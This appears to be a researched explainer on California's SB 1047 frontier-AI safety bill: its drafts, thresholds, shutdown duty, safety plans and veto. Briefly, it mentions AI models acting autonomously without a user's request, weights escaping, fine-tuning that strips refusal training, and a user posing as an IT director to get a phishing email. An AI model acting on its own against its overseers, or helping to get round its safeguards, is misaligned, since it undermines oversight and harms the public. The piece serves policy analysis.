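# California's SB 1047: a light-touch AI safety bill received as heavy regulation

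## The bill, who wrote it and why it was called light-touch

Senate Bill 1047 was a 2024 California bill about catastrophes that the largest AI models might help to cause. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill, whose full title was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. A company that trained a model above a certain size and cost would have had to write a safety plan, follow it, test the model before release, and answer to the state's attorney general if it failed to meet these requirements. Both houses of the Legislature passed the bill in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

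Supporters called the bill light-touch, arguing that it set a general duty and let companies decide how to meet it. Much of the industry fought it as heavy regulation. Both descriptions are hard to judge without some idea of the alternatives.

### What a law can ask of a company

Licensing restricts a company the most, because the company needs an authority's permission before it trains or releases a model, much as a drug maker needs approval before it sells a drug. With an audit, the company can go ahead, but an outside examiner checks its conduct against a standard, which may be the state's or the company's own. Under negligence law, no one inspects the company. It chooses its own precautions and pays for harm only if a court later finds that they fell short of reasonable care, meaning the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. Under strict liability, the company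 pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. A disclosure duty requires the company only to tell the state or the public what it is doing.

Rules that leave a company more discretion are not always less expensive for it. Strict liability gives a company more freedom over its methods than negligence does, because no court reviews them, but it can cost far more. So when supporters pointed out that SB 1047 did not impose strict liability, they were talking about how much a developer might have to pay, not how much it could decide for itself.

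California also had a negligence rule already. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), cites section 1714 of the Civil Code, which makes people liable for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A developer whose carelessness injured someone could have been sued under that section with or without the new bill. SB 1047 mostly added duties that applied before anyone was hurt, and it combined several of the tools above: a written plan, publication, outside audits, and a general duty of care that the attorney general could enforce.

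### Origins and sponsors

Wiener had written technology law before, including California's 2018 net neutrality statute. He wrote on Lawfare that the AI bill began when people he trusted, including AI lab employees and startup founders, asked him to talk about AI safety. At the dinners and salons that followed, he said, guests were excited about the technology but worried that the public was relying on non-binding pledges from the labs. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author favoured the bill and used anonymous supporters as sources, gives a similar account. If these accounts are right, the idea came from inside the AI world, which helps explain why the bill's backers thought of it as friendly and seem to have expected a better reception.

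The first version appeared in September 2023 as SB 294, an "intent bill", which is an outline that a legislator publishes for comment before the full drafting. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, Senator Scott Wiener's office described a scheme in which labs would test their most advanced models and disclose how they planned to respond to danger signs. A reviewing body would assess those disclosures and carry out further audits as needed, and there would be "strong liability" for foreseeable harm. The reasoning came from Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Wiener's team had consulted. He argued that labs could remove most of the risk and keep almost all of the benefit if they had clear policies for spotting early warnings and reacting to them. The law would only have to ensure that the policies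 existed and that labs could be held to them.

In California's legislature, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that promotes and often helps draft it. SB 1047 had three sponsors with rather different aims.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit led by researcher Dan Hendrycks. In 2023 the Center published a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Action Fund focused on the core of the bill, which dealt with catastrophic risk, and wanted the state to adopt the best practices of the leading labs. The Center got its money from Open Philanthropy, which had ties to effective altruism, a movement that focuses heavily on AI as a threat to human survival. Fortune (2024) reported that Garry Tan, chief executive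 of the startup incubator Y Combinator, was already publicly mocking that connection by July.

Encode Justice, a youth movement for "safe and equitable" AI, wanted guardrails for the generation that would live longest with the technology. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, complained that a handful of corporations dominated the AI market, and she praised the bill's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. According to Astral Codex Ten, CalCompute was her group's idea, and somebody struck a deal to combine the group's proposals with those of the safety advocates. If so, the deal came early, because CalCompute was already in the 2023 sketch. In that sketch, Wiener's office traced the idea to a Stanford proposal for a national research cloud.

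### From introduction to veto

The bill went through twelve printed versions. The dates and votes below come from the official bill history, as reproduced in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

| Date (2024) | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduced the bill | |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee approved it | 9–0 |
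| 8, 16 and 30 April | Three rounds of amendments; "reasonable assurance" became the safety standard | |
| 21 May | Senate passed the bill | 32–1 |
| 5 June | Wiener amended it again | |
| 18 June | Assembly privacy committee approved it with amendments, printed on 20 June | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee approved it with amendments | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee approved it with the largest concessions, printed on 19 August | 11–3 |
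| 22 August | Last amendments, on the Assembly floor | |
| 28 August | Assembly passed the bill | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate accepted the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |
| 9 September | The bill reached the governor | |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoed it | |

Published figures for the last two votes differ. Wiener's office announced 49–15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and 29–9 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, probably from provisional counts, and some commentaries, including Astral Codex Ten, repeated them. The roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) names 48 members in favour and 16 against. Another 15 recorded no vote.

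Senate opposition to the bill grew even as the bill became less strict. One senator voted against it in May, when it included a stricter safety standard and a new state office to oversee developers, and nine voted against it in August, after amendments had removed both. The concessions may have kept some votes that would otherwise have been lost, but it is hard to explain the increase in opposition by the bill's wording alone.

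### Cloud checks, whistleblowers, prices and CalCompute

Four provisions sat somewhat apart from the safety rules for developers, and they fit the light-touch label unevenly.

The first concerned companies that rent out computing power. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered any operator of a cluster theoretically capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. (At full capacity, a cluster of that size would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations, the amount of training at which a model could first fall under the bill.) When a customer used enough computing power to train such a model, the operator had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose. It also had to assess whether the customer meant to train a "covered model", one large and costly enough to fall under the bill. The operator had to keep the records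 for seven years, give them to the attorney general on request, and be able to shut down the customer's computing resources promptly. Banks have a similar duty, called "know your customer". Fines were up to $50,000 for a first violation and could total $10 million for related violations.

The whistleblower rules covered more than the rest of the bill. A developer could not stop employees from telling the attorney general or the labor commissioner that the company was breaking the safety rules, or punish them for it. Employees were also protected if they warned that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm (mass casualties, or damage on the scale of $500 million), even if the model was too small for the bill's other duties and the employer had broken no law. "Employee" included contractors, unpaid advisers who worked on these risks, and corporate officers. Developers also had to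 run an anonymous internal channel for complaints and send monthly updates to the person who complained. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of AI companies added to the push for such rules with an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public.

Until August, the bill also included pricing rules. They would have required developers selling access to covered models, and operators of large computing clusters, to publish a uniform price schedule and not discriminate between customers. Discounts for public bodies, universities and non-commercial research were exempt. These rules were the part of the bill that most resembled public utility regulation, and they had little to do with catastrophes. Wiener dropped them after startups and larger companies warned of unintended consequences, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Nathan Calvin, the Action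 Fund's senior policy counsel.

CalCompute, a proposed computing cluster, was meant to give academics, startups and community groups computing power on a scale that only large firms could afford. Press releases described the bill as "establishing" the cluster, but under the final text a consortium would only have drawn up a framework for it and reported to the Legislature by 1 January 2026. Even that depended on lawmakers funding the work in a later budget.

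### The case for the label

In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, Senator Scott Wiener's office promised "clear, predictable, common-sense safety standards" and said that developers should take "reasonable care", which became the bill's legal standard only in August. In the same release, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern machine learning, praised the bill as legislation "with real teeth". By July, Wiener had begun calling it "a really light touch, basic safety approach" that applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train, as he put it in an interview carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2024). After the Assembly vote, he said that it merely wrote into law what the largest companies had already promised to do.

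Legislative staff had made a similar case in an unusually combative analysis for the 18 June hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). It sought to correct "misconception" and called the requirements "not onerous". The cost threshold spared all but the largest developers, it argued, and the required risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines, as well as procedures those developers already claimed to follow. It also denied that the bill created "a state-sponsored licensing regime".

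The best-known statement of the claim is from 7 August, when Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called SB 1047 "a remarkably light-touch piece of legislation". Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Lawrence Lessig teaches law at Harvard, and Stuart Russell teaches computer science at Berkeley. Their reasons were that the bill had no licensing regime, did not require companies to get an agency's permission before training or deploying a model, relied on companies' own assessments of risk, and did not hold companies strictly liable even if a catastrophe occurred.

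The first two reasons are the same, since a licence is prior permission, and they describe the state's role correctly. No version of the bill gave an official the power to approve or refuse a model in advance. But the June amendments came closer to prior approval than the word "self-assessment" suggests. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an outside auditor before releasing a model, and a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have accredited the auditors. The final text replaced this with a yearly audit that was not a condition of release.

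The third reason holds for the initial judgment about a model, but less so for the final one. The developer wrote the plan and ran the tests, but the bill also prohibited releasing a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, and the attorney general could disagree with the developer about what was unreasonable. The fourth reason holds for every version of the bill, but it leaves out the standard then in the text. On 7 August that was still "reasonable assurance", which critics read as something close to a guarantee of safety. It was changed to ordinary reasonable care eight days later. Calvin's later statement that the bill had been light-touch "from its earliest stages" is harder to accept, because the March version required a developer to determine before training began whether it could rule out dangerous capabilities, and to certify that determination under penalty of perjury.

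Critics rejected the "light-touch" description from the first week, and even neutral readers used harsher terms. Eight days after the bill was introduced, the law firm Benesch sent its clients an alert, *California Senator Scott Wiener Introduced New Bill* (2024), with "kill switch" in its headline, referring to the duty to be able to shut a model down. By the April hearing, a coalition of industry associations had come out against the bill. In June the California Chamber of Commerce, writing for the opponents, called the requirements vague and in places technically infeasible, and objected that developers would face harsh penalties for failing to foresee what other people did with their models. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* predicted a "chilling effect" on research.

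Amendments could address objections to the bill's text, but not disagreement about the risks. The professors had called the bill light "relative to the scale of risks we are facing", and their judgment depended on that phrase. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and opponent of the bill, told KQED that startups would end up paying lawyers, auditors and consultants to guard against "purely hypothetical risks". The professors' answer about startups was that few would ever spend $100 million on training a model. They found it much harder to answer the charge that the risks were hypothetical, because they conceded that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain and relied on expert judgment that the risks were probable enough to act on. A reader who did not share that judgment had no reason to consider even a self-written safety plan a light requirement.

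## Which models, harms and modified copies the bill covered

A company's obligations under SB 1047 depended first on whether it had a covered model, and in June 2024 perhaps no company did. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the threshold was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model then in existence. Opponents still feared the bill would harm startups, universities and programmers who share models freely. Some of these fears rested on wording later removed from the bill, so the date of each draft matters.

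### The coverage test in the final text

The California Legislature's final text covered two kinds of model. The first was any model whose training took both more than 10^26 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer) and more than $100 million in computing costs. The second was any model made by fine-tuning a covered model, meaning adjusting it through further training, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

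The dollar figures counted only the cost of computing power, not salaries or data. Developers had to make their own reasonable estimate of that cost, using the average price of renting computing power in the cloud when training began, even if they owned their chips.

A model that a startup trained from scratch with $20 million of computing power would fall outside the bill, however capable it was. A model that another company trained with $120 million of computing power would be covered only if the training used more than 10^26 FLOP. If that much computing power cost $130 million to rent, the second model would not be covered either.

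Now suppose a third firm downloads the $120 million model and fine-tunes it for $3 million. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the August text, states that anyone who fine-tunes a model with less than $10 million of computing power is not a developer, so the third firm has no duties. It is less clear whether the second firm is still responsible for the altered copy. The bill made the original developer responsible for "covered model derivatives", which the guide describes as any copy or modified version. But the final definition included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, the $3 million fine-tune was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one.

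This was probably a drafting mistake. The June version of the clause had no cost condition, and the bill's backers would have had little reason to exempt the cheap alterations that worried them. A court could have interpreted the clause to avoid the problem, because the bill called for liberal construction to serve its purposes. In any case, the second company would have had to test its own model for what other people might turn it into.

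### From performance to price

The first definition of a covered model contained no dollar figure. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024 and models that could be expected to perform similarly on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. It also covered models that fell below "the relevant threshold" on one benchmark but had similar general capability, and it did not define that threshold.

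In the week the bill was introduced, the policy analyst Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI* that it would apply to startups as well as large corporations, because it covered any model that performed well enough, regardless of the budget behind it. He pointed to how quickly small models catch up. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch in 2022, had hundreds of billions of parameters. By early 2024, a new open model with a small fraction of that number was matching or beating it almost every week.

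The spring amendments made the test clearer but did not remove the problem. By the April hearing, the California Senate Judiciary Committee described only two ways for a model to be covered, exceeding the FLOP threshold or performing similarly. The California Legislature's text of 8 April then tied "similar performance" to what a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP could do in 2024. The bill would therefore cover more models every year, because the standard was fixed while the cost of meeting it kept falling, and a startup in 2027 might well have met the standard on a modest budget.

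So Ball read the bill correctly, although the early drafts were a little easier on companies behind the frontier than he implied. A developer could clear a model in advance if it would score lower on every relevant benchmark than an already cleared model and have no greater general capability. A startup trailing the leaders could have cleared its models this way, though still under penalty of perjury.

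On 5 June, Wiener removed the performance test and added the $100 million floor, as the California Legislature's marked-up text shows. This addressed Ball's objection, because the bill would no longer have covered a startup that matched a frontier model for $5 million, however well its model scored on benchmarks.

Engine (2024), an advocacy group for startups, called the change an improvement in its letter of 6 August but still thought the thresholds arbitrary. It argued that as computing got cheaper, officials would either raise the thresholds to keep up with the frontier or lower them to cover more companies. But the state body that could have revised the FLOP figures from 2027 had no power over the dollar figures, so only a new statute could have brought a $20 million model trained from scratch under the bill. Falling prices would instead have taken models out of the bill's coverage. If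 the price of computing power halved, a training run that had cost $150 million would cost $75 million and no longer qualify, even though the resulting model was just as powerful. The committee's staff noted that the Legislature might one day have to lower the cost threshold for this reason.

The floor did not guarantee that every covered developer would be a large company. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, told Fortune that covered models might also come from public or philanthropic organisations. The final text included nonprofits but apparently exempted public agencies, because it defined a "person" as a nongovernmental body.

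### What counted as critical harm

A covered model triggered the bill's duties, but those duties concerned only a short list of disasters. The final text called them critical harms:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
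- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the conduct causes death, serious injury or loss of property and would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties", and the last item was open to interpretation. After June, lawmakers narrowed the cyberattack item by requiring that a model carry out the attack or give precise instructions for it. Ball had shown in February that GPT-4 would write a phishing email to the staff of a wastewater plant if the user posed as the plant's IT director, and he asked how any developer could rule out such help. Under the final wording, the email alone would probably not have counted, because the model would neither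 have carried out the attack nor explained how to do so.

Early drafts of the bill counted only harms that would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model. The Assembly committee found this too generous to developers. Its staff wrote that the test might not cover a robot's stabbing spree, since the robot's maker could just as easily have picked up a knife. The June amendments replaced the general test with an exclusion for information that was already publicly accessible. The staff called this exclusion imperfect, partly because material found online might have come from another advanced AI.

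The August amendments excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find without the model. In Calvin's biological example, a recipe that anyone can look up would be excluded, but expert synthesis of obscure virology papers into a usable weapon would count, even if every paper was public. This test is sensible but hard to apply, because the developer has to judge how much the model adds to what a determined amateur could work out alone.

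The bill also excluded harm from a covered model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the other software's ability to cause the harm. Nor did it count harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable. Calvin gave the example of an attacker who turns a safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have built the dangerous one from scratch. The original developer would not be responsible for the result.

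The bill's list of harms did not include bias, fraud or deepfakes. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the bill's best-known critics, objected to this omission, and she was right that the bill would have done little for people facing those harms. But the omission also kept the bill from applying to most everyday uses of AI.

### Modified copies and the "kill switch"

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. In 2024 most people called such models open-source. Startups and universities depend on them because someone else has already paid for the training. Engine's better argument was that a startup far below the threshold would still suffer if large developers stopped releasing weights. The dispute was therefore mostly about what obligations the few covered developers would have for copies they no longer controlled.

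The answer changed several times. This is how the rules on fine-tuned copies and on shutting models down developed.

| Text (2024) | When someone else's fine-tuning ended the original developer's responsibility | What the developer had to be able to shut down |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Never; only an independently trained model was separate | The model and all copies and derivatives held by "a person" |
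| 5 June | Above 25% of the original training computation | Copies held by the developer or a computing-cluster operator, except those under standard open licences |
| 20 June | At 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Training, the covered model, and derivatives the developer controlled |
| 22 August and final | At 3 × 10^25 FLOP and a cost above $10 million | Training, and models and derivatives the developer controlled |

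MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explains the 25% rule by citing the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's view that whoever did most of the work bears the consequences. The fixed figure that replaced it, 3 × 10^25 FLOP, was close to the 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP that the old rule gave for a model right at the threshold. For larger models, the fixed figure favoured the original developer. Responsibility for a model trained with 10^27 FLOP would have passed to the fine-tuner after 3% of the original computation instead of 25%.

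The $10 million floor would have protected fine-tuners if compute prices fell by more than two thirds or officials lowered the FLOP threshold. If 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million, the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs $30 million, so the floor has no effect at that price. Calvin presented the floor as permanent because it would matter if prices or the threshold fell. He added that someone who fine-tuned an already fine-tuned model would take on duties only if their own work alone crossed the threshold.

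The shutdown duty, known as the "kill switch", became the bill's most famous provision. In its April letter, CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, objected that requiring developers to build shutdown capabilities into their models would impede open release. The 8 April wording supports this objection because it counted any individual or company as a "person". The definition therefore covered copies on strangers' computers, which developers who publish weights cannot switch off. A developer could avoid the duty only by clearing the model as free of dangerous capabilities.

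The June amendments removed most of the problem. The 5 June text exempted copies under a licence that the developer had not granted at its discretion or negotiated separately. The usual open licence fits that description, but CalChamber found the clause hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient". The Assembly committee then replaced it with a simpler definition covering derivatives "controlled by a developer". An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so the duty no longer applied to downloaded copies either. The staff assured open-source programmers that downloaded models would contain no "immutable kill switch".

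Seven weeks later, Li (2024) made the most influential version of the claim in a commentary for Fortune. She wrote that the bill required a kill switch in every model above the threshold, and that programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone might delete. She also described the threshold as a certain amount of computing power "or" a cost of $100 million, but since 5 June a newly trained model had needed to meet both conditions. In an open reply, *Dear Fei-Fei*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that the shutdown duty no longer applied to open models once they had left the original developer's control.

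Marcus was right about the main point, but Li's fear had some basis. The June definition of shutdown still listed "a covered model" without specifying that the developer had to control it, so a reader could worry that it covered more than the developer's own copy. Until the August amendments, the bill also let courts order the deletion of a model and its weights, though only after harm or when a threat was imminent. The California Legislature's text of 22 August limited the shutdown of covered models, as well as derivatives, to those "controlled by a developer". After that, the claim that the bill put a kill switch in downloaded models was wrong.

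The bill's rules for computing clusters still included one remote shutdown requirement. Operators would have had to be able to cut off their largest customers, including those running somebody else's open model. This would not have affected a student running a downloaded model on a university machine.

### The objection that survived

In *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, an interview published by Stanford Law School, the law professor Mark Lemley acknowledged the changes for open-source developers but thought compliance would remain a significant burden, because developers cannot track what others do to their code or make sure that an off switch still works. The final text had already addressed the off-switch problem by not requiring one for copies outside the developer's control. The tracking problem was harder to dismiss, because developers had to take reasonable care that harmful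 actions could be traced to their models and to derivatives of them, with no exception for copies they did not control.

The safety rules themselves posed a more serious difficulty. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to favour the kind they prefer. Ng (2024), in *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California’s Proposed AI Law is Bad for Everyone*, noted that there was no known defence against fine-tuning that removes this training from an open model. His letter attacked the term "hazardous capability", which the Assembly committee removed in June, but his point about fine-tuning did not depend on that term.

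The bill's final text counted "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse" as a post-training modification, and developers had to test for the risks of such changes. A developer also could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Consider two companies with equally capable models, each able to give real help to someone making a biological weapon. The first keeps its weights private, filters requests and can cut off a suspicious user. The second publishes the weights, and a stranger removes the model's refusals in an afternoon. The first company might well satisfy the bill while the second might not, even though neither wanted its model misused.

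Supporters could reply that this difference reflects a real difference in danger. Carnegie Endowment (2024) summarised Wiener's view as encouraging developers to reduce risk at the source without unduly burdening open development, and the bill let developers release any model whose modified versions posed no unreasonable risk. But that judgment was uncertain, because developers had to predict what strangers would do with the model. The bill also voided any licence terms that shifted a developer's liability under the bill onto those strangers.

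The committee's staff also wrote that it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee safety across the range of alterations for which the bill held it responsible. That range extended to alterations using nearly a third of the computing power of a threshold-sized model. OpenAI had told customers that its models began to change their behaviour after far less, 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or around 200,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). The staff cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, which would make 200,000 tokens about one part in 65 million of the original training. The bill was later changed to require reasonable care instead of a guarantee, but it did not specify how much foresight a court would expect of developers.

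### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

Computing power was a useful trigger because developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins, which is when the bill's first duties applied. Performance is closer to what lawmakers cared about, but nobody can measure it until the model exists. Ball accepted that developers could forecast coarse benchmark scores, but doubted that they could forecast the specific abilities that matter for weapons or cyberattacks.

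The committee's staff defended the threshold of 10^26 FLOP without much confidence. They thought GPT-4, trained with about a tenth of that compute, was unlikely to cause a critical harm. But they could imagine a later model trained with as much compute as GPT-4 becoming dangerous as training data and designs improved, and they could also imagine models at 10^26 FLOP proving harmless. The European Union had set a comparable threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

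Developers have since passed the higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took roughly 4 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. It projected that about ten models would exceed 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch relies on estimates because the leading companies rarely publish their training figures. The bill may have covered no developers when the Assembly committee debated it, but it would have covered several within two years if their training runs also cost more than $100 million.

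The bill would have missed some strong models. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3, the base of its R1 reasoning model, with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and put the rental cost of the final training run at under $6 million. R1, released in January 2025, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. It would have fallen below the final text's computing threshold by a factor of about thirty, and well below its cost threshold.

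Reasoning models like these also use a lot of computing power while answering, but the bill counted only what was used in training. It did not settle how to treat the long rounds of reinforcement learning that now follow the initial training. If a company used 8 × 10^25 FLOP for the first stage and 4 × 10^25 for the second, the total would exceed the threshold. But if the second stage counted as fine-tuning, the bill would not cover the model, because it covered fine-tuning only when the starting model was already covered.

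Distillation was a clearer gap in the bill. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, and the small model gains part of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek did this with R1, making versions as small as 1.5 billion parameters. Even if the large model had been covered, the distilled model would not have been a derivative under the bill's definition, because it was not a copy, and it would usually have cost far too little to be a covered model itself.

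The April performance test would have covered more of these models, because it did not depend on how a developer achieved the result. Wiener dropped the test in June to reassure startups, and in September Newsom cited the danger of smaller models as a reason for his veto.

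## The safety plan each developer had to write and follow

The bill required a developer to write a safety plan, called a safety and security protocol, before it began training a covered model. Most of the developer's other duties depended on this plan.

### From the plan to the release

Take a company about to spend $150 million on computing power for a new model. Under the California Legislature's final text, it first had to protect the model against theft and tampering, including by attackers with a lot of skill and money, and make sure it could shut the model down. It also had to have a plan describing protections that would meet its duty of reasonable care if it carried them out successfully. The plan had to include:

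- a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- an explanation of how the tests dealt with later modifications, and with the possibility that someone would use the model to create another covered model;
- the conditions under which the company would shut the model down;
- the procedure for changing the plan.

The plan's requirements had to be objective and detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether the company was following them. Otherwise a company could have written a plan too vague to violate.

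The bill left most other details of the plan to the developer. It did not name any test, define a dangerous result or list the safeguards such a result should trigger, and it did not quantify "unreasonable risk". The developer had to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, but did not have to adopt them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, joked in his *Guide to SB 1047* that the bare definition of a protocol would have let Meta submit a plan requiring it to laugh at safety. The bill's required contents ruled that plan out, but they still allowed plans of very different quality.

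The company had to put senior staff in charge of making sure that employees and contractors followed the plan. It also had to publish a copy, redacting only what it reasonably needed to in order to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The attorney general could ask for the full version, which the public could not obtain through a records request. If the company changed the plan materially, it had 30 days to publish the new version.

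Before releasing a trained model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, the company had to assess whether the model could reasonably cause or materially enable a critical harm. So a company that wanted its engineers to use a new model to write software had to assess the model first, even if no customer would use it. The company had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and keep the records for as long as the model was available plus five years. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model or use it beyond those three purposes.

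Within 30 days of a model's first release or use, the company had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement had to describe the critical harms the model might cause and explain how the officer had checked that the company was complying. It also had to estimate the risk that the safety plan would not be enough even if the company followed it. Requiring this estimate was unusual because the attorney general might later sue the company.

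Each year, the company had to review the plan in light of the model's abilities and industry practice, re-evaluate its safeguards and submit a new statement. From 2026, it also had to hire an outside auditor.

### Reporting incidents within 72 hours

The company had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Nobody had to be hurt for an event to count, but it had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways:

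- the model did something on its own that no user had requested;
- someone stole or misused the model's weights, or the weights escaped or leaked;
- an important technical or administrative control failed;
- someone used the model without authorisation to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

The 72 hours began when the company learned of the incident or knew enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. If engineers found convincing signs at noon on Wednesday that model weights had been stolen, the report was due by noon on Saturday, even if they had not worked out who took them.

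Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, asked in a letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee for developers to have 15 days to report a safety incident, rather than 72 hours. It argued from its experience of releasing models that the shorter deadline was more likely to distract the people responding to an incident than to help them. Lawmakers kept the 72-hour deadline. A June amendment probably mattered more to developers. It limited reportable incidents to those that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The text of 8 April had no such condition and would have counted any unauthorised access to the weights of a model that the developer had not cleared as safe.

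### Following the plan was not always enough

Many of these duties were procedural. The company had to write a plan, follow it, publish it, keep records and send reports. A manager or the attorney general could check most of these duties off a list. The light-touch label fits them well because the company chose nearly everything in the plan.

The company also had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. So it could follow its plan exactly and still violate the bill. Suppose the plan tested for biological risks with a multiple-choice quiz, the model scored poorly, and the company released it. The attorney general could argue that a reasonable developer would have had biologists spend a few weeks trying to get dangerous help from the model. Under the final text, the quality of the plan and how faithfully the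 company followed it were relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care, but not conclusive.

The two groups of duties overlapped, because the plan had to describe protections that amounted to reasonable care. A company with a detailed but inadequate plan might therefore have failed the duty to have a plan. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thought the bill reasonable overall, discussed an earlier draft in *Thoughts on SB 1047*. He wrote that developers had a lot of flexibility in designing their tests and safeguards, but the state could penalise them if it found the result unreasonable. He thought this arrangement might also protect careful companies, which could point to a process they had followed well.

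Anthropic proposed that the state require companies to publish a safety plan, follow it and tell the truth about it, but let them decide what it contained. The plan's quality would matter legally only if a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. This would have been a lighter law than SB 1047, and it came from a company that took catastrophic risk seriously. The bill's final text moved towards the proposal by restricting when the state could seek penalties, but it kept the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

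### Ruling out danger before training

The spring drafts had a different first step. Under the California Legislature's text of 8 April, a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A hazardous capability was the ability to enable one of the critical harms. The developer had to leave a margin for safety and allow for modifications after training.

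A developer that could make the determination certified it to the Frontier Model Division and avoided most of the bill's other duties. A developer that could not had to write a safety plan, secure the model, prepare for a shutdown and follow all the guidance the bill recognised. It also could not begin training if there was an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, would use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. If tests after training showed that the model was harmless, the developer could make the determination then and drop most of the duties.

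Dean Ball's doubts about forecasting a model's specific abilities applied to this test, since models often develop unexpected ones during training. In Hyperdimensional, he asked whether Apple could guarantee that a MacBook it had not yet built would never be used to cause substantial harm. The comparison is a little unfair, because the bill concerned catastrophic harms that would be much harder to cause without the model, and a laptop contributes little to most of those. But he was right that prediction is difficult. A developer had very little evidence for ruling out danger from a model more capable than any before it.

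Ball was less convincing when he wrote that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony, because the certification was made under penalty of perjury. Perjury means stating something one knows to be false, so an honest mistake would not have qualified. The April text also excused good-faith errors if the developer reported them within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties.

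CalChamber called the arrangement a "catch-22" in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in June. It argued that a developer had to train a model to find out whether it was dangerous, but could not train the model until it had made the determination. The second half of this was wrong, because a developer without the determination could still train the model if it accepted the further duties. On 16 April, Wiener had made this clearer by changing "shall" to "may", so that developers no longer had to attempt the determination, as the California Legislature's marked-up text shows. He also renamed the determination the "limited duty exemption", which described its effect better.

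The complaint about prediction applied more strongly to the ban on starting to train a model that posed an unreasonable risk. That ban covered the developers who could not rule out danger, and they too had to judge a model before it existed, though they could count their planned safeguards in its favour.

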